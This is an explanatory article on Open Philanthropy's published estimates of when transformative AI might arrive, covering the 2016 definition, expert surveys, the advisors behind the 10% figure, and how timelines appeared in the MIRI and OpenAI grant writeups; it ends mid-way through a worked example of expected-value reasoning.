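# Open Philanthropy's published AI timeline estimates, 2016 to 2021, and their use in grant rationales

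## The funder, its writeups and the meaning of transformative AI

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organisation and, in the late 2010s, the largest funder of AI safety, the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Between 2016 and 2021 its staff published several estimates of when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The 2016 estimate was a chance of at least 10% within twenty years, and later ones were a 50% chance by around 2050 or 2060. Over the same years the organisation gave roughly $200 million to work on the risks of such AI, and it described its grants on public pages, sometimes with its reasons. People still disagree about how much the estimates contributed to those reasons.

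### The organisation and its AI grants

Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. GiveWell (2017) says Open Philanthropy started as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017. Karnofsky led it for many years and left in 2024. Tuna and Moskovitz remained the main donors. Open Philanthropy wrote that it "recommended" grants because its staff chose them but the money came chiefly from Good Ventures.

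Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In its announcement, it said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion and had begun supporting AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It keeps many of the older documents on its website, with an editor's note that some of their content may be outdated.

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI started with what it called a shallow investigation, a brief look at a field to decide whether it deserved a longer one. The resulting 2015 page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, contains only a loose remark about timing, that it seemed plausible that "some time this century" people would build systems able to do many or all human cognitive tasks. On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced that the organisation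 planned to make the subject a major priority that year. He gave the case for doing so in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (which shares its main title with the 2015 page). There he described a larger bet than the organisation was placing on any other cause in 2016, though more of senior staff time than of money. He was not sure that there would be anything very large to fund.

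Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put Open Philanthropy's total giving to work on AI risk at around $7.5 million by October 2016. Of that, $5.5 million went to a new centre at Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Five months later, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, $30 million over three years, four times the October total.

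No official grant total for 2016 to 2021 is at hand, but an outside analysis allows a fair estimate. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, which its author wrote during a paid work trial at the research group Epoch, fitted a straight line to the annual totals from 2015 to 2021 and found them rising by $9.34 million a year, in 2020 dollars. That slope and the accompanying forecasts imply an average of about $31 million a year, or about $215 million over the seven years, though the analysis does not state that total. Nearly all of it belongs to 2016 and after, since the October 2016 figure leaves room for at most about $2 million before the Berkeley grant.

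The fitted line explains only about 42% of the variation between years, partly because Open Philanthropy often committed several years of money at once. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the example of an $11 million grant in 2021 that was to support the Berkeley centre for five years. The same overview puts Open Philanthropy's giving to AI safety from 2017 to 2024 at about $336 million, about 12% of its total giving in that period. The median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and the average was $1.67 million, so a small number of large grants account for most of the money. If forecasts of AI's arrival influenced where the money went, the influence is most likely to show in those large grants.

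AI received a minority of Open Philanthropy's giving throughout this period. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger, 2022) reported over $400 million in recommended grants for 2021 across all causes, and the largest part went to GiveWell's recommended charities.

### Two definitions

Karnofsky gave two definitions of transformative AI in the May 2016 post. The loose definition covers any AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He arrived at this comparison by asking how the most extreme scenario for each cause would compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought most causes would fall short but AI might not, and he pointed out that two transitions of this size had occurred in the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300.

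Because so much in this definition depends on judgement, Karnofsky added a detailed one. AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology, where people later come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
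- AI systems that could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of all wages, or both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre, once it is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The descriptions about science and jobs concern what the systems could do, so a system could meet them even if human scientists went on working beside it and employers were slow to replace anyone. The description about jobs does not mention a revolution, so cheap machine labour would count from the day it existed, even if the economy had yet to change. It also refers to the jobs of 2016, so the appearance of new occupations would not change the criterion. Nobody could tell on the day whether a system met the description about science, because that would depend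 on what people later concluded about a technology the system helped to create.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the loose one, but neither strictly implies the other. He used the detailed definition for predictions that needed detail. The 2016 probability is therefore the probability that at least one of that definition's conditions is met. A reader who doubts that machines will do most of the world's paid work by 2036 has disputed only one of these conditions, and would still have to consider automated science and AI-centred weapons or surveillance.

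This breadth distinguishes transformative AI from two better-known terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the wording Karnofsky took from Wikipedia, is the intelligence of a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Both terms compare a machine with humans across the full range of intellectual abilities, while transformative AI is defined mostly by its effect on the world. Suppose an AI system could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, but could not negotiate a contract or teach a class of ten-year-olds. It would be neither AGI nor superintelligence, but on Karnofsky's account it could be transformative.

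An AGI would probably be able to do most jobs and so would count as transformative AI. The same forecaster should therefore usually give transformative AI at least as high a probability by a given year as AGI. Karnofsky relied on this, writing that it mattered to his forecast that there were many possible paths to transformative AI, not all of which required copying all, or even most, of what human brains do.

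In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on the staff, complained mildly that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood how large a change it described, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made "industrial revolution" sound ordinary. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than any that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. This fits a little awkwardly with the 2016 post, in which one of Karnofsky's examples was a speedup of science comparable to the Scientific Revolution. The two can be reconciled, because a change in the pace of research is different from a change in human welfare, but the concept never had a precise boundary.

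### How to read a timeline

A timeline estimate consists of a kind of AI, a year, and a probability that such AI exists by the end of that year. A complete forecast would give a probability for every year, forming a curve that starts near zero and never falls. The median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. Someone with a median of 2050 thinks the AI is as likely to arrive after 2050 (or never) as before, and may still see a substantial chance that it arrives by 2035. Surveys of researchers often ask for the years for 10%, 50% and 90%, because readers can infer little about the rest of the curve from a single point.

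"At least 10% by 2036" sets a minimum probability for a single date. Two forecasters can both assign exactly 10% to arrival by 2036 and still have medians nearly ninety years apart. If the yearly chance of arrival, *h*, is constant from 2016, then (1 − *h*)^20 = 0.9, so *h* is about 0.53%. The probability then reaches one half after about 132 years, which puts the median near 2148. If the yearly chance instead starts at about 0.24% and doubles every decade, as computers improve and funding grows, the median falls around 2060.

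The range of possible medians is even wider than this. "At least 10%" is also consistent with 60%, which would put the median before 2036, and a forecaster who thinks such AI will probably never exist has no median year at all. Karnofsky's 2016 posts offered no median. He did write that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away", which is compatible with the 10% floor, as the steady curve shows. He chose the twenty-year window because philanthropy has often taken decades to produce results, especially when it built up a field of research, and twenty years is urgent by that standard.

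A 2021 claim about 2036 also covers only fifteen years, whereas the 2016 claim covered twenty. With a constant yearly chance, an estimate of exactly 10% over twenty years falls to about 7.6% for the remaining fifteen if transformative AI doesn't arrive in the first five. On that assumption, a 2021 estimate of more than 10% by 2036 was an increase, although the figure and the year look the same.

Finally, the year refers to the arrival of the AI, which may come well before its effects, so a world that still looks familiar in 2036 would not by itself refute the forecast. Muehlhauser explained that he and his colleagues did not necessarily expect change on the scale of the industrial revolution to be complete within the next few decades. They thought there was a decent chance that developments in AI would by then have made it more or less inevitable, much as the consequences of the industrial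 revolution may have been nearly guaranteed by 1810, though most had yet to happen.

### Grant writeups and staff estimates

A grant writeup is the public page on which Open Philanthropy described a grant. Every page gives the recipient, amount, date and focus area. Many add little more than a sentence on the grant's purpose, but some are much longer. The page for the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), sets out the background, the case for the grant, the questions for a later review and the personal ties between the two organisations. Staff explained that they wrote at that length largely because of the grant's size and unusual structure.

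Even the long pages are second-hand summaries of the grant investigator's reasoning. The investigator is the staff member who examined the proposal and made the case for it inside the organisation. According to a note on the OpenAI page, the investigator reviewed the text but did not write it. OpenAI staff also read it before publication. The same note about the investigator appears on a much shorter page from April 2021, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, which covers $1 million for that year's class of fellows and names Daniel Dewey as investigator. On the size of the OpenAI grant, staff conceded that it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking".

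This limits what one can infer from a writeup, whether or not it mentions a timeline. If it does, the organisation was willing to give that timeline publicly as a reason, which is good evidence that it played some part in the decision. If it does not, the investigator may have had no use for a forecast or may have taken one for granted, or the drafter may have left it out to save space. An omission from a two-sentence page is therefore very weak evidence that timelines played no part, though it is rather stronger evidence when the page argues for the grant at length.

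A separate problem is whose forecasts these were. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, a later Open Philanthropy reading list that includes the works behind all three headline estimates, warns readers not to look for an institutional view on AI: "No such view exists". It adds that program staff often disagree with one another, as do grantees.

The disclaimer is a bit too strong for the 2016 number, which was Karnofsky's own estimate but which the organisation used in setting its priorities. Karnofsky defined the term in the first person plural and gave the probability in the singular, and in the companion post he called his views fairly, though not perfectly, representative of the staff who worked on the cause. But he headed the organisation, published the estimate on its blog, and wrote that the cause would not have ranked as high without this view. By 2019 Muehlhauser presented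 the figure in a footnote as something "we think".

The later estimates had less official standing. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, circulated the 2020 biological anchors report as a draft. Karnofsky published the Most Important Century series in 2021 on Cold Takes, a blog he kept outside his work for the organisation. But he and Berger told readers of the annual review that the series incorporated much of Open Philanthropy's research. From June 2021, as co-chief executive, Karnofsky also oversaw the grants meant to improve the very long-run future and the programme officers who worked on them.

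The three headline estimates compare as follows.

| Date | Author | Estimate | Event forecast | Official status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Karnofsky | At least 10% within 20 years, held with moderate robustness; at least 1%, held with high robustness | Transformative AI, on the detailed 2016 definition | The head's own probability, on the organisation's blog; restated in 2019 as what "we think" |
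| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | Median around 2050 | Transformative AI, defined by its effect on economic growth | Draft report by a staff member |
| 2021 | Holden Karnofsky | More than 10% by 2036; about 50% by 2060 | Transformative AI, with the focus on AI that automates scientific and technological advancement | Personal blog of the co-chief executive, drawing on Open Philanthropy research |

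## 2016: at least a 10% chance within twenty years

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He called this view "moderately robust", meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would agree. He called the view that the probability was at least 1% "highly robust", meaning he was highly confident that such an investigation would support it.

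He also wrote that there was no solid basis for such an estimate and that the attempt might be "an entirely futile exercise". He argued that every kind of evidence he had collected was compatible with the 10% figure and none justified a lower one, though each kind had major flaws.

The view was fairly new to Holden Karnofsky. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written later in 2016, he recalled first hearing about the risks of advanced AI in 2007, from supporters of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For years he assumed that the real experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to give them. By early 2015 he had concluded that no such group of experts existed. Over the rest of that year he also changed his mind significantly about how soon transformative AI might come.

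### Expert surveys

Karnofsky discussed surveys and trends first because he expected readers to look for them, but he gave them much less weight than his conversations with researchers. He relied on a review of AI timelines by Muehlhauser, who had followed the small field of AI forecasting since 2011 and did no new literature search for the review. Muehlhauser thought only one existing expert survey avoided the obvious problems. The participants in most of the others were mainly people outside AI, enthusiasts for human-level AI, or people the organisers had chosen without an objective criterion.

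The exception came from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reported a survey of four groups conducted in 2012 and 2013. One group, called TOP100, consisted of the hundred most cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked each person for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

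| Probability of high-level machine intelligence | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

The means are later than the medians because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none in the past. By either average, the 10% year fell within twenty years of Karnofsky's post. He also thought high-level machine intelligence, like AGI, was mostly a narrower concept than transformative AI. Interpolating roughly between the answers gives about a 30% chance by 2036 using the medians and about 12% using the means. Both figures are consistent with his 10% floor, and the medians would have supported a much higher one.

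Only 29 people in the TOP100 group responded. To find out whether sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the non-respondents for an answer. Two replied, both with earlier dates than the group's averages. This gives no evidence that sceptics stayed away, but two replies are very little evidence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, invited as part of another group, refused to take part in what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom also left anyone who ticked "never" out of the averages. Across all four groups, only 2 of 170 respondents did so for the 10% question, so the omission hardly affects the figure Karnofsky needed, but 28 did so for the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to "gauge the perception" of the field, not to produce well-founded predictions.

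Karnofsky's main complaint was that people answered such surveys off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. He thought this could bias the answers in either direction. People who agreed to answer might be unusually excited about the technology, and people tend to be optimistic about fields they don't know well. But someone who extrapolated from AI's past progress might overlook how fast the field was growing. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. And if a few very general methods were enough, an average of the answers would give the researchers working on those methods no more weight than anyone else.

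Karnofsky applied the same standard to pessimists about AI progress. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and suggested that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky thought this could well be right for certain kinds of AI, but he had found no systematic argument for it.

Muehlhauser raised a problem that bears more directly on Karnofsky's figure. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to guess 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date seems unreasonable without a clear path and a later one seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. He thought a chart of past forecasts seemed to show the median predicted date moving back by about a year every year. If forecasts behave like that, expert agreement on "a few decades" reflects forecasters' habits and is only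 weak evidence about AI.

### Trend extrapolation

The usual way to extrapolate a trend towards human-level AI was to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and when a computer that powerful would be affordable. Muehlhauser collected several such calculations, mostly from the research project AI Impacts. By a method associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, computing power equivalent to a brain already cost about $3 an hour. Other assumptions gave dates between 2027 and 2055 for a machine that could compete with a person earning $100 an hour, and one estimate ran from 2042 to 2087.

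Muehlhauser gave these results very little weight. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude. Better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware, so there is no fixed amount of computing power at which human-level AI becomes possible. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to also expected software to be the bottleneck. As an example, he quoted a remark that we have probably had the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time without knowing how to build tiny robots that find their own energy and survive outside the laboratory.

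He found it interesting that these simple extrapolations agreed so well with the experts, but warned that the two were not independent. Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made their hardware extrapolations famous, and many survey respondents had probably been influenced by them. He summarized what people knew about when human-level machines would arrive as "Very little". His own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable.

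Karnofsky concluded from this only that computers might already match the brain's raw processing power, or had a reasonable chance of doing so within twenty years. He would have thought quite differently about the question if there had been clear evidence that such machines were several decades away. The hardware trend therefore removed a possible objection to the 10% estimate but did little to establish it.

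### Three advisors and a list of open problems

The estimate relied mostly on long discussions with three machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Karnofsky described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They were early in their careers, and he considered them to be on the cutting edge of the field. Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which Amodei now heads. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews includes Olah in a circle of people whose early personal bets on AI he once thought were bad and now thinks paid off spectacularly.

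The discussions considered whether AI would advance piecemeal or through a few general methods. Reading a scientific paper, choosing a research question and designing an experiment might each need their own kind of algorithm, in which case machines would have to acquire human abilities one specialised insight at a time. Alternatively, the brain might reuse a small set of algorithms for all of these tasks, and a few general methods in AI might then bring rapid progress on many tasks at once. Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with both possibilities. Progress had looked piecemeal for most of the history of AI, but recent results had moved him towards the second view.

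Those results came from deep learning, a general method for fitting very complex models to data with many-layered neural networks. Daniel Dewey listed advances that had impressed or surprised academic researchers, leaving out self-driving cars and IBM's victory on the quiz show Jeopardy!, which had mostly impressed the public. In the ImageNet image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. On a standard test of transcribing telephone speech, the error rate fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Another system reached human-like play across many Atari games without separate tuning for each, which was more directly relevant to the question of general methods. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that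 one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI.

To judge how plausible that was, the three advisors drew up a document on "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that seem important and that humans can do, but that researchers had not yet managed to reproduce in machines. Open Philanthropy hosted a meeting with three more early-career researchers, and all six went on refining the document. Karnofsky did not publish the list or say how many problems it contained. He did describe what he had learned from it:

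- The list was not clearly a very long one, though he thought it highly possible that the group had overlooked many problems.
- Many of the problems might share solutions, and extensions of deep learning might solve many of them.
- No problem clearly required a large number of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further direct study of the brain.
- Some could still prove very hard. Unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data without labels, was his example of a problem that could slow the field down dramatically.

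The estimate came from the same people, about half a dozen young researchers, after months of discussion. Karnofsky wrote that an aggregate of their subjective views pointed to a probability of 10% or greater. He did not use a formula to derive that probability from the list, and he did not publish the individual estimates. In effect, he rounded down the researchers' views, then checked the result against surveys and trends that he considered weak evidence.

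### Objections

Karnofsky had asked his friends, and he conceded that they were not a representative sample. But he had no access to comparable discussions among other researchers, and he thought it would be wrong to discard detailed evidence because of its source. His ideal was a Delphi exercise, in which a diverse group of leading researchers would make forecasts and revise them over several rounds, but he doubted that such people would give it the time.

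Karnofsky sought outside criticism, especially from sceptics. In the companion post, he reported requesting 35 conversations with researchers who had no strong ties to the organisation, and holding 25. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but several high-profile researchers he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had apparently not spent much time on the subject. He listed the risk of an echo chamber among his remaining reservations. The conversations are decent evidence that well-informed people did not find his view absurd, but they give little support to any particular probability.

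He had worried that people who answer surveys about human-level AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it, and the same concern applies to his own advisors. They had thought far harder about the subject than the survey respondents, but the selection bias was probably worse. Drawing up a list of obstacles to transformative AI takes months and, as he noted, was unlikely to advance anyone's career, so it should appeal most to people who already think the subject is urgent.

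Readers could not correct for this, because the conversations were undocumented. Karnofsky openly acknowledged the problem. He thought outsiders could check his account of the surveys and trends, but he did not think that evidence justified his conclusion by itself. For the open problems, he saw no way for readers to reach his view except by becoming technical experts or forming relationships with experts as trusting as his own.

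#### False alarms

AI researchers had been badly wrong about timing before. Muehlhauser checked the original sources and placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science by about 1978. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser also found that later writers had exaggerated some of the hype. Minsky denied making a notorious prediction of human-level intelligence in three to eight years, which *Life* magazine attributed to him in an article full of errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within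 twenty years and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

By his account, few experts after about 1973 thought human-level AI was possible in the medium term. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, narrow programs that reproduced specialists' decisions. AI researchers coined "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against overselling.

Karnofsky concluded from this that there had been at least one period of serious overoptimism, and he thought there was a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would have believed the forecasts made then. But he saw little sign of another such period after the 1970s. He was willing to discount researchers' claims because people are generally overenthusiastic about their own field, but he did not think the historical record justified discounting them much further.

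Muehlhauser's attempt to imagine himself in the 1960s makes the comparison less reassuring. He thought he might well have fallen for the hype if he had studied the subject for under 15 hours and talked mainly to optimists like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of serious study, he thought he would probably have sided with the doubters, especially after 1965, when Dreyfus published a critique that Muehlhauser found impressive in hindsight. Another doubter was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers and answered Minsky's optimism at a 1961 panel with "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" By 2016 Karnofsky had put in far more than 40 hours, but he had spent many of them with a small group of researchers who were excited about the leading method of the day. He did not report examining the arguments of any sceptic like Dreyfus at similar length.

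Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that his staff were trying to understand how past long-term technology predictions had performed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, partly because many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge. In later writing on Cold Takes, Karnofsky described the same difficulty in judging the record of futurists.

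#### An extreme claim

Some critics told Karnofsky that a prediction this dramatic needs exceptionally strong evidence. He partly agreed, but thought the agricultural and industrial revolutions showed that such transitions happen. He also thought each had arguably made another more likely by speeding up innovation.

Karnofsky did not put a number on this, but a rough estimate is easy. If two transitions in 10,000 years reflect a steady rate, the chance of one in any twenty-year period is about 0.4%. Counting only the last 300 years, which had one transition, raises it to about 6%. Both figures cover any kind of transition, with or without AI. To justify an estimate of at least 10%, evidence about AI in particular has to make up the difference, which is much larger if the longer period is used. Karnofsky returned to the objection in 2021 in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, where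 he tried to formalise the reaction that a claim is "too wild".

He also replied that surveys implied a 90% chance of transformative AI well within 200 years, so the only real question would be when it arrived. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the averages behind the 90% dates exclude everyone who answered "never", about one in six respondents across the whole survey.

#### Pascal's mugging

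A Pascal's mugging is an argument that you should hand over your money because the promised reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it justifies doing so. Karnofsky had long rejected such arguments and had once thought they were his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters, though MIRI itself also rejected them. He now had to explain why his own case for working on AI was different.

Karnofsky answered that the 10% came from investigation and did not merely reflect an inability to rule something out. He would have given a much lower probability if the list of open problems had been longer and more diverse, or if his advisors had been more pessimistic. He also thought the figure was very unlikely to fall below 10% without at least six to twelve months of further work or new information.

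He also claimed he could tell a 10% chance from a 5% chance. Without the investigation, he wrote, several other developments might have looked about as likely as transformative AI, but he gave them a 5% chance or less over the same twenty years. One was that meat grown from stem cells would compete with traditional meat on real-world demand. Another was that the market would have a cancer drug as effective as Gleevec, a very successful leukaemia treatment, but for a broad range of cancers. He could name several difficult steps for cultured meat, some of which would require slow experiments and regulatory approval, but he could find no comparable obstacles for AI.

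The comparison with cultured meat shows that Karnofsky did not assign 10% to every exciting technology. Whether the absence of known obstacles should count so strongly in AI's favour is more doubtful. People could list the steps to cultured meat because they knew roughly what the finished process would involve. Nobody had such a plan for transformative AI, so there could have been obstacles that nobody was able to identify. Muehlhauser suspected that forecasters in this situation drift towards "10 to 50 years". Karnofsky's defence has to be that his advisors could see far enough ahead to notice any obstacles, so the argument again depends on how much one trusts the advisors.

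I think the charge of Pascal's mugging fails even for a reader who rejects the 10% estimate, because people insure against risks as likely as the 1% he held with high confidence.

### A minimum with no best guess for the date

If the yearly chance is constant, a probability *p* over twenty years puts the median 20 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − *p*) years away. A 10% probability gives a median about 132 years away, and the 1% that Karnofsky held most firmly gives nearly 1,400 years. At 20% the median is 62 years away, and at 30% it is 39.

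A probability curve that rises more steeply after the twenty-year window can give nearly the same 10% but a much earlier median. The mean TOP100 answers, for example, were 2034 for a 10% chance and 2072 for a 50% chance, which is 56 years after the post. Karnofsky thought a wait of more than a century was quite plausible. The constant annual chance gives such a wait a probability of 59%, while interpolating between the TOP100 means gives about 24%.

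Karnofsky's 2016 estimate set a minimum probability for a near date, so both "AI in twenty years" and "AI in a century or more" would misstate it. A funder can use that minimum to decide whether to prepare for early arrival, but would need probabilities for more dates to choose between work that would be useful in 2030 and work that would be useful in 2060.

### From the probability to the priority

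In the companion post, Karnofsky judged AI by the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause: importance (how many people a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it), and tractability (how much a funder can achieve). He used the 10% estimate as part of his case on importance and tractability.

Karnofsky treated the 10% probability as a discount on the importance of AI risk. He thought the stakes were so much higher than in any US policy issue the organisation had considered that they more than made up for "a 10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". To use invented figures, suppose that money spent on AI risk does a hundred times as much good as money spent on policy reform if transformative AI arrives within twenty years, and none if it arrives later. Spending on AI risk would then do ten times as much expected good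 at a 10% probability, and the same amount at 1%. Karnofsky did not publish a multiple or a break-even probability and, unlike in this example, he saw value in the work even if transformative AI arrived later.

He had also compared AI with other developments that could change the world as much, including radical advances in biology, very cheap clean energy and atomically precise manufacturing. Apart from pandemics, which the organisation already worked on, he doubted that most of them were much more likely than transformative AI within twenty years. Unexpectedly fast progress in AI could speed up almost any of the others.

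Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He used to put significant weight on the argument that transformative AI would use methods so different from existing ones that early technical safety research would be irrelevant. That argument is much weaker if the AI may arrive within twenty years, since its methods are then more likely to resemble existing ones. So the estimate made the cause look more urgent and early work on it less futile. But Karnofsky gave a separate reason for changing his mind. After more conversations about specific technical problems, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward signal, he believed there was plenty worth doing however long transformative AI took.

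Open Philanthropy could judge how neglected the field was without forecasting AI timelines. The 2015 investigation that preceded Karnofsky's posts had estimated that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, each had an annual budget of about $1 million.

In the post on timelines, Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably still have been a focus area if he had not held his view about the next twenty years, but that the view was important for prioritising the cause as highly as he planned to. In the companion post, he wrote that if he thought the chance negligible, AI would still be a focus area but a lower priority. Neither passage covers a chance of 3% or 4%, which a reader who thought his estimate somewhat too high might choose instead. The estimate clearly affected the cause's rank in 2016, and with it the cause's claim on senior staff time, but did not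 decide whether Open Philanthropy would work on AI at all.

He wanted the choice of individual grants to depend much less on forecasts. His principles for the programme included favouring work that would be useful in a variety of scenarios over attempts at precise prediction. One of his main aims was to get more people, especially those with strong technical backgrounds, thinking about how to reduce the risks, so he planned to support academic centres, fellowships and existing research groups. He thought the growth of the field could be useful even if the specific projects produced no useful results.

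## Grants of 2016 and 2017 and the twenty-year window

Open Philanthropy staff mostly followed Karnofsky's plan to rely little on forecasts when choosing individual grants, but in two writeups from these years they cited the possibility of transformative AI within twenty years. In the 2016 writeup on MIRI, they counted it against the research they were assessing. In the 2017 writeup on OpenAI, they gave it as part of the reason the grant was so large.

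### The review of MIRI

MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. Much of it dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove. Few people clearly had the background to judge such work, so Open Philanthropy organised a review of five recent results that MIRI considered among its best. Two of the technical advisors examined each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety. Staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

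They wanted to know how relevant the agenda was to reducing the risks and how much progress MIRI had made on it. The twenty-year window came up only in relation to the first question. The advisors generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial, and some thought solutions would be helpful but hard to reach. The advisors had a "strong consensus" that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning.

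Staff did not publish the advisors' reasons for this. A plausible one is that a deep learning system learns its behaviour from training, and a theory of how an ideal reasoner should treat unproved theorems offers no obvious way to control that behaviour. Twenty years would also be little time to turn such a theory into something engineers could use.

Three of the four advisors, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, were the researchers whose judgement informed the 10% estimate. The fourth, Paul Christiano, had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The advisors' consensus was about what would be useful if AI came early, so it did not depend on the estimate, and someone who put the chance of early AI at 1% could have agreed.

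The point about timing takes up one sentence of a long writeup, and staff left it out of their summary. Their two main reservations there were that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research they might fund. The advisors' consensus supports only the second reservation, and staff called that reservation "particularly tentative".

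Reviewers mostly found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one paper a notable exception. Open Philanthropy staff compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion with its researchers.

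Staff recommended giving MIRI $500,000 instead of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Their reasons for giving anything did not depend on AI timelines. They thought their own assessment might be wrong and that MIRI would bring more technical people into a neglected field. They also wanted to reward its early work on the value alignment problem, which is roughly how to give an AI system goals that match what people want. The doubts about progress and the advisors' general scepticism would probably have ruled out the larger grant even if nobody had held a view about timelines.

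### "Sooner than expected"

The OpenAI grant of March 2017 gave Karnofsky a seat on the laboratory's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and less from the money. Staff wanted close ties with an industry organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. They thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best.

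Staff cited timing when explaining why the grant was so much larger than others in the field. They wrote that the cause would be disproportionately important if transformative AI came "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)". If it did, they thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

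Under the 2017 wording, arrival within twenty years would be sooner than staff generally expected, which puts their median after March 2037. Staff did not give a date of their own. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate had left open whether the median fell within twenty years. The size of the OpenAI grant is not a sign that Open Philanthropy expected transformative AI soon, because staff justified it partly by a scenario they thought would probably not happen.

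### The leverage argument

An unlikely case can weigh heavily in a decision if a grant would do much more good in that case than in others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within twenty years, and that a grant does nine units of good if AI arrives by then and one unit otherwise. The first case contributes 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 units to the expected value and the second contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so half the expected value comes from a case with a 10% chance.

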